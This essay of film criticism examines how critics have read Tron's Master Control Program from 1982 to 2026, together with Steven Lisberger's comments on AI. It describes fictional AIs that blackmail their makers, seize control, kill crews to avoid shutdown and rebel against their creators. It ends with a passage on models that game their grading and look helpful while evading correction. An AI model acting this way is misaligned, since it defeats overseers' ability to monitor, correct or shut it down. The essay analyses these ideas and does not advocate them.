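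He expressed that doubt most strongly to Polygon. He said people have to accept many limitations and are now creating an entity that potentially has none, and he asked whether we want a version of ourselves and our thinking without limits. He said we envy its ability to think, and it may come to envy our bodies. He also said that "one of us is going to have to be dominant," and that either we will be the parent or the AI will start treating us like children.

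Lisberger's worry about limits is easier to understand alongside his earlier comments on art. In 2010 he told Den of Geek that artists do their best work when they have only a block of marble, or a pencil and a piece of paper, and that "When you can do anything, you get a problem." He was talking about computer graphics, but someone who believes that limits make people better at what they do has a reason to distrust a mind without limits, whether or not it is hostile.

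This is a real change from 2010, when he described the machine villain as bits and bytes behind a big face, and from 2017, when he found the digital world comforting because people could control it. The obvious cause is the progress of AI in between, though he does not say so in the quoted remarks. He also had a film about AI to promote, which gave him a reason to make the subject sound momentous.

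### A Master Control Program as the hero

That film, *Tron: Ares*, brought back the title that Lisberger had associated with obsolete hardware. Its hero, Ares (Jared Leto), is a Master Control Program. Sandell (2026), in *The Grid Hits the Streets*, an article for the effects company Industrial Light & Magic, describes Ares as reporting to Julian Dillinger (Evan Peters), the head of a rival to Encom. Stobie (2026), in the companion piece *ILM’s Jeff Capogreco and Jhon Alvarado Take Us Into the Grid*, writes that Ares rebels against Dillinger, his creator, and looks for a code that would let him exist permanently in the real world. Eve Kim (Greta Lee), an Encom executive, becomes his ally.

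The new film turns "Master Control Program", the name of one villain in 1982, into a position that a program can hold, and a program who holds it can disobey his maker and be right. Jodie Turner-Smith, who plays Ares's fellow soldier Athena, told the Comic-Con audience that Ares is having an awakening, or "maybe malfunction in Athena's mind". Viewers are supposed to side with Ares because Dillinger is ruthless and Kim is kind. This fits Lisberger's question about who will be the adult, because the program behaves better than the man who made him.

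The decision to give the hero the old villain's title could have come from any of several people, so it is not evidence of Lisberger's own views. D23 (2025), Disney's fan club, lists him as one of six producers. The writer was Jesse Wigutow, who told Gizmodo that breakthroughs in AI had challenged every draft of the script.

### A dominant AI without the doom

While promoting the same film, Lisberger said that he was tired of apocalyptic predictions and that either people or AI will have to be dominant, which sounds rather like the start of such a prediction.

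The two views are partly compatible, since he could take the contest seriously and still be sick of hearing that it is lost. He said that one side would have to dominate, but he did not say that it would be the AI. At Comic-Con, he objected to gloom largely because he thought that inspiring capable people was the way to avoid a grim future. Asking who will be the adult also assumes that people can still take that role.

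Extending the parent comparison causes a problem, because children grow up. Parents are in charge only for a while, and they have done well if the child no longer needs them to be. If AI is a child without limits, human dominance is temporary, and what matters is theKIND of adult it becomes. Lisberger's mirror comparison suggests that AI will take after us, so we should behave well, which would explain his longing for grown-ups. But *Tron: Legacy* contains a counterexample, because Flynn, a decent man, makes a copy of himself that becomes a dictator.

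His remedy also does little to address his fear. Artists who experiment with AI can learn what it does well and where it fails, much as Lisberger learned about computer graphics by visiting the companies that made it in the 1970s. Their stories can get the public thinking about dominance before anyone has it. But neither gives artists a say in what an AI company builds or a way to stop a system that is out of control. In the first film, stopping the MCP took a security program that ran independently of it and a User who could get inside the system.

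The mismatch probably arises because Lisberger thinks of AI in two ways. When he talks about mistakes and artists, he treats it as a powerful new tool, like the computers that drew the light cycles, and his dislike of doom fits this view. His unease fits the view he takes when he talks about dominance, where he treats AI as another party that could feel jealous and look down on us. In the published excerpts, no interviewer asks him which view he believes. A search of news coverage found no remarks by him on AI from 2026.

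## How critics have read the Master Control Program, 1982 to 2026

Most critics who reviewed *Tron* in 1982 wrote about how it looked. The review site Rotten Tomatoes quotes six of them. Carrie Rickey of the Village Voice thought no film had a better claim to the phrase "state of the art". John Coleman of the New Statesman liked some of the effects but found the fun "at kiddy-level", and Phil Kloer of the Florida Times-Union joked that a computer seemed to have written the film as well as made it. None of the six quotations mentions the Master Control Program (MCP), though each is only a line or two long and the full reviews may well have discussed it. Reviews quoted elsewhere had much the same emphasis. Janet Maslin of the New York Times, in a passage on IMDb, called the film beautiful "but dumb", and Phil Edwards, in the British magazine Starburst, called it "a genuine Fantasia for the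 80s".

The Christian Science Monitor's *Walt Disney's 'Tron,' the ultimate computer movie* discussed the story in more depth. Its reviewer liked the film best when electronic circuits debate whether Users exist, but thought the plot was probably too weak to work without the visuals. The reviewer called the MCP "sinister" and "evil" but didn't discuss what kind of mind it might have.

In an interview in the same article, Lisberger explained the villain's defeat. He said he had wanted to avoid an "apocalyptic" or "heavy" approach, and that the film represented the "humanizing" of computers by showing the defeat of their "big brother" overtones. People could keep computers from running their lives, he said, by understanding them "from the inside". He compared this to saying that "the best way to predict the future is to create it", which closely resembles a well-known saying of Alan Kay, the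 film's consultant. Lisberger was discouraging journalists from apocalyptic readings 43 years before he complained about apocalyptic predictions for AI.

Mike Coffey came closer to interpreting the film in the November 1982 issue of Creative Computing, a magazine for computer hobbyists. Coffey, who had worked for a big company and used big computers, enjoyed the story's "rebellious anti-establishment flavor". As an occasional programmer, he also enjoyed hearing programs talk about Users as if they were gods. He thought the film's strongest message was that brilliant people can do powerful things with computers. His examples were Flynn, who thrilled the public with his games, and Dillinger, who "enslaved an entire company with his control program". Coffey's reading treats the MCP as Dillinger's instrument and emphasizes who controls the computer.

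The rock magazine Creem gave one of the few hints of a rogue AI in the 1982 coverage when it described Flynn as trying to "terminate a runaway program". Flynn is actually looking for a file when the MCP captures him, but "runaway" implies that nobody controls the program.

### The company and its mainframe

Fifteen years later, the novelist and journalist James Flint developed the anti-corporate theme that Coffey had enjoyed into a full reading of the film. In *Religion and the Net* (1997), Flint identifies the MCP with IBM, Flynn with Steve Jobs and Alan with Bill Gates. He describes *Tron* as a film about the change from central, shared mainframes to personal computers. In 2009, Lisberger told /Film that Gates had done to IBM what Tron does to the MCP.

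Flint and Lisberger disagree about the ending. Lisberger described a liberation that had more or less come true, whereas Flint points out that the winners take over the company. He calls the film a tale of "the succession of the rich", and he doubts that spreading computers also spreads power. He compares this to the trade in holy relics in medieval Europe. A church needed a relic to receive the pope's blessing, so whoever controlled the relics controlled where churches went, which roads pilgrims took and, eventually, trade. Rome still held the power although the relics were scattered across the continent. Flint concludes that the "Master Programme" is usually "a straw man", because a network can keep serving a center after the old figurehead has gone.

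The film supports Flint's reading well. Flynn wants credit and money for his games, and nothing at the end suggests that he will give Encom's software away. But the reading works only if the MCP stands for a company. It explains why Alan's terminal goes dead, but it doesn't account for the scene in which the MCP blackmails the executive who is supposed to own it.

In *Paranoid Machines*, an essay for a San José State University journal, Brown (1999) avoids this difficulty by calling the MCP a "non-human corporate entity". On this view, the program does not stand for the people who run the corporation, and it can overrule them. Brown also asks why the MCP doesn't kill Flynn, as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would have done. The MCP even stops Sark from killing him at one point.

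Brown concedes that careless writing could explain why the MCP brings in the man who can destroy it, but he prefers the stranger explanation that perhaps destruction will free it from the grid. He compares the MCP to the artificial intelligences in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, which manipulate people into releasing them. He also takes the film's last moments, when the city looks like a computer circuit, to suggest that "we have all become programs". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Tron* more mildly raises the possibility that the shot makes the whole film "a light-hearted text about determinism".

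Brown admits that he is partly playing a game. The MCP gives no sign of wanting to die, and it hides behind a shield and transfers its functions to Sark to avoid death. Brown is more persuasive when he compares the game grid to office towers and venture capital committees, where people compete fiercely within limits that somebody else has set. The programs in *Tron* spend most of their strength fighting one another, which helps the MCP.

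### The tyrant and the believers

Flint and Brown explain little about why the MCP cares what programs believe. Seitz (2009) focuses on this question in a guest post for the criticism site Overthinking It. He calls *Tron* "a relentless religious text" and notes that the MCP suppresses a religion it knows to be true. In his reading, Tron is a crusader and Flynn is a Christ figure who comes down from a higher world, is appalled by the oppression he finds, sacrifices himself by leaping into the MCP's beam, and goes back up. The games recall the fate of Christians in Roman arenas. Seitz connects these religious themes with the rise of televangelism in the Reagan years.

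One of Seitz's readers objected that Flynn enters the computer because the MCP traps him, not because he loves the world inside it. The same reader wondered what to make of gods who don't know that anyone worships them. Both objections fit the film. The savior in Seitz's reading arrives by accident, while trying to prove a copyright claim.

Seitz also suggests that the MCP without its mask looks like an aged rabbi, perhaps an allusion to Caiaphas, the high priest who condemns Jesus in the Gospels. This is unlikely, because Lisberger traced the face to a computer-generated juggler and the Wizard of Oz, and his family history makes a villainous rabbi an odd choice.

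Liel Leibovitz based a different religious reading on Lisberger's family history when *Tron: Legacy* came out. Tablet's *Tron and the Jewish Question* describes both films as, in large part, tales of religious persecution. It quotes Lisberger as saying that his father was a German Jew who escaped the concentration camps by hiding for years. His mother's father was sent to Dachau, and his grandmother used connections to get him out. This history makes it harder to take lightly the scenes in which Sark forces captured programs to choose between renouncing their belief and dying in the games.

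The evidence is still circumstantial, because Lisberger was talking about his family in those lines and did not mention the MCP. Leibovitz's argument is also mostly about Clu, who in the sequel commits genocide against programs that came into being by themselves, and the parallel is much closer there. Leibovitz did not think the films should make anyone afraid of computers. He wrote that rogue machines were "probably not a clear and present danger", and he worried more that people were starting to think like machines.

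Reactor makes the best case against putting too much weight on religion, arguing that the film never explores the idea in any depth. In a comment on The Bulwark, someone who claims to have supervised the film's background painting recalls a first cut of almost three hours, with more about religion and about "data pirates". The crew sat silent when it ended. The commenter says the filmmakers could not completely remove the bond between programs and Users because the plot needs Tron to gain new powers from Alan. Nobody has confirmed the commenter's identity, but if the story is right, the theme is thin because the editors cut it to keep the film moving.

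### A takeover story, twelve years after Colossus

The reading of the MCP as an AI bent on taking over the world appears mainly in retrospectives. In 2002 Emily Soares wrote for TCM that the program runs amok and does not fear even its maker, though she was more interested in the film as a story of tyranny and compared it to *Metropolis*. Reactor writes that the MCP absorbs programs and that its ultimate goal is, "naturally", to take over the world.

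Sonny Bunch developed the idea further in *Tron's Evolving Vision of the Technological Present*, published in The Bulwark in October 2025. He finds Dillinger interesting because he is "almost accidentally evil", an executive "who loses control of his creation". He calls the scene in which the MCP explains that it would run things better than people do "Not quite prophetic, but … maybe?" "Almost accidentally evil" is a generous description of Dillinger, who stole Flynn's games deliberately, but it fits his dealings with the MCP, since he never meant to hand it the company. The strongest evidence for Bunch's reading is the scene in which the MCP blackmails Dillinger, which is hard to reconcile with the corporate readings.

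Films had shown AI takeovers well before the MCP, however. A history of screen AI that Michigan Public (2023) and KQED both carried covers HAL, Colossus and *WarGames* (1983), but not *Tron*. The University of Michigan's Science Fiction Filmsite goes back to *Gog* (1954), in which Russian saboteurs alter a military base's computer so that it turns on its makers.

HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001* (1968), kills most of the crew when they plan to disconnect it. The entry "2001" in an online scholarly project on computers in film calls HAL "arguably the most influential single homicidal AI in cinema history". HAL wants to keep running and finish the mission, but has no plan to govern anyone.

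In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Dr. Charles Forbin switches on a supercomputer and irrevocably gives it control of American missile defense. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, joins forces with it and holds the world hostage to keep the peace. It tells people that rule by a machine is better than rule by other humans, which is essentially the MCP's argument to Dillinger. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the "neurotic" HAL with Colossus, which is "emotionless, arrogant". The MCP is also arrogant, but it isn't emotionless, because it gets bored.

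In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous series, the AI researcher David Pynadath argues that Colossus wins mainly because it controls the world's nuclear weapons. He says it hardly needs its superior intelligence, because anyone with those weapons could do as well by threatening to fire them. Its makers also left out an off switch because they feared Soviet interference, so nobody can shut it down the way an astronaut can shut down HAL's higher functions.

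The MCP has no missiles, and its only physical weapon is a laboratory laser. It has to acquire the power that Colossus receives on its first day, and *Tron* is more original in how this happens. The MCP takes over ordinary commercial software from banks and insurers and uses what it learns to make people obey. Colossus also grows by joining with another system, but Guardian is its equal and joins willingly, whereas the MCP takes Crom, a program that calculates interest, against his will.

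*Tron*'s setting inside the machine is partly new. Menick observes in *OK Computer* that Forbin is "literally the sole inhabitant of the computer" when the audience first meets him. But Forbin is walking among hardware, while *Tron* fills the interior with programs that are characters with friends and jobs, so the audience can see how the MCP's growth harms those it absorbs.

ScreenCrush's history of evil computers argues that HAL and Colossus let their films explore humanity's place in the universe, while *Tron* uses the MCP only as "a straightforward nemesis". It then praises *The Matrix* (1999) for what it considers a revolutionary idea, that people could enter the machines' world and make the software work for them. *Tron* had done this 17 years earlier, when Flynn repaired a wrecked Recognizer from the inside and Tron carried Alan's code to the MCP's core.

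The character Tron had a predecessor of sorts in *The Invisible Boy* (1957), in which a robot helps people stop a supercomputer from taking over the Earth. Unlike the robot, Tron is software that monitors other software, and Alan wrote it before he knew that the MCP was dangerous.

### The program that stays loyal

The most current reading comes from Ryan Britt, writing in Inverse ahead of *Tron: Ares*. In *Tron: Ares Is About To Deliver On A Strange Promise*, Britt (2025) argues that the 1982 film suggested a need for "some kind of A.I. check on other A.I. programs". He thinks Google is already the world's MCP, but that the world still lacks a Tron. A modern Tron, in his view, would be an independent, benevolent program that counters the selective summaries people get from ChatGPT or Grok.

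The comparison with Google is loose, because the MCP blackmails an executive and plans to run the Pentagon, and Google does neither. The argument about checks is better, because Alan did design Tron as an independent watchdog. But Tron needs Alan and Flynn to bring the MCP down, so the film's check on AI depends on people as well as on another AI. A watchdog can also be reprogrammed to serve the other side. In *Tron: Legacy*, Clu captures Tron and turns him into a masked enforcer called Rinzler. Anyone building Britt's benevolent program would have to prevent that. The first film avoids the problem by making Tron incorruptible.

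/Film drew a related conclusion the same year, calling the original "surprisingly optimistic about AI" because a loyal program leads the fight against the rogue one. It compares the plot to purging a virus and attributes some of the optimism to advanced AI still being mostly an aspiration in 1982. It also complains that the film leaves out human hubris and foolishness, which is hard to accept given Dillinger's role. The main point is sound, though. The scholarly entry on *2001* sees HAL's murders as a critique of computers that become more dangerous as they become more intelligent, whereas *Tron* has intelligent programs on both sides.

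This optimism depends on a loyalty that the film barely explains, and it doesn't explain the MCP's disloyalty much better. Den of Geek's *The Most Evil Artificial Intelligences in Film* (2018) objects that there is "no real reason given for why or how" the MCP diverts business and government resources to make itself more capable. The complaint about "how" is a little unfair, because the film shows the MCP absorbing programs, but the complaint about "why" is stronger. The MCP says that it is bored and would do a better job, and Dillinger says that he programmed it to want too much. Neither remark explains why a chess program that absorbed accounting software would want to govern the Kremlin.

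One of Seitz's readers raised the matching problem about the good programs, asking what "a sinning program" would look like and what would happen to one that set aside its purpose. Some captives renounce their Users under threat while Tron and Ram don't, and the film gives no reason for the difference.

The film hints at two reasons why Tron is loyal and the MCP is not. The first is that programs take after the people who write them, and Alan is honest while Dillinger is a thief. The second is that Tron has one User, whom he can hear, whereas the MCP is made of parts taken from many owners and tells Sark that no one User wrote it, so it may have nobody to be loyal to. The second idea is more interesting, but it is an inference from that one line. Neither would much help an engineer who had to make a program loyal and then check that it was.

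None of these critics compares the MCP with the danger that AI researchers now describe, and the comparison only partly fits. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI systems could take over. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The MCP boasts about how well it could run things, but it is grading itself, and nobody in the film trains it to please a grader. It also tells Dillinger its plans before carrying them out. A model that had learned to game its grading might keep looking helpful while people could still correct it. Dillinger would then have had no warning, and Tron, whose job is to shut down unscheduled contacts, might have found none.
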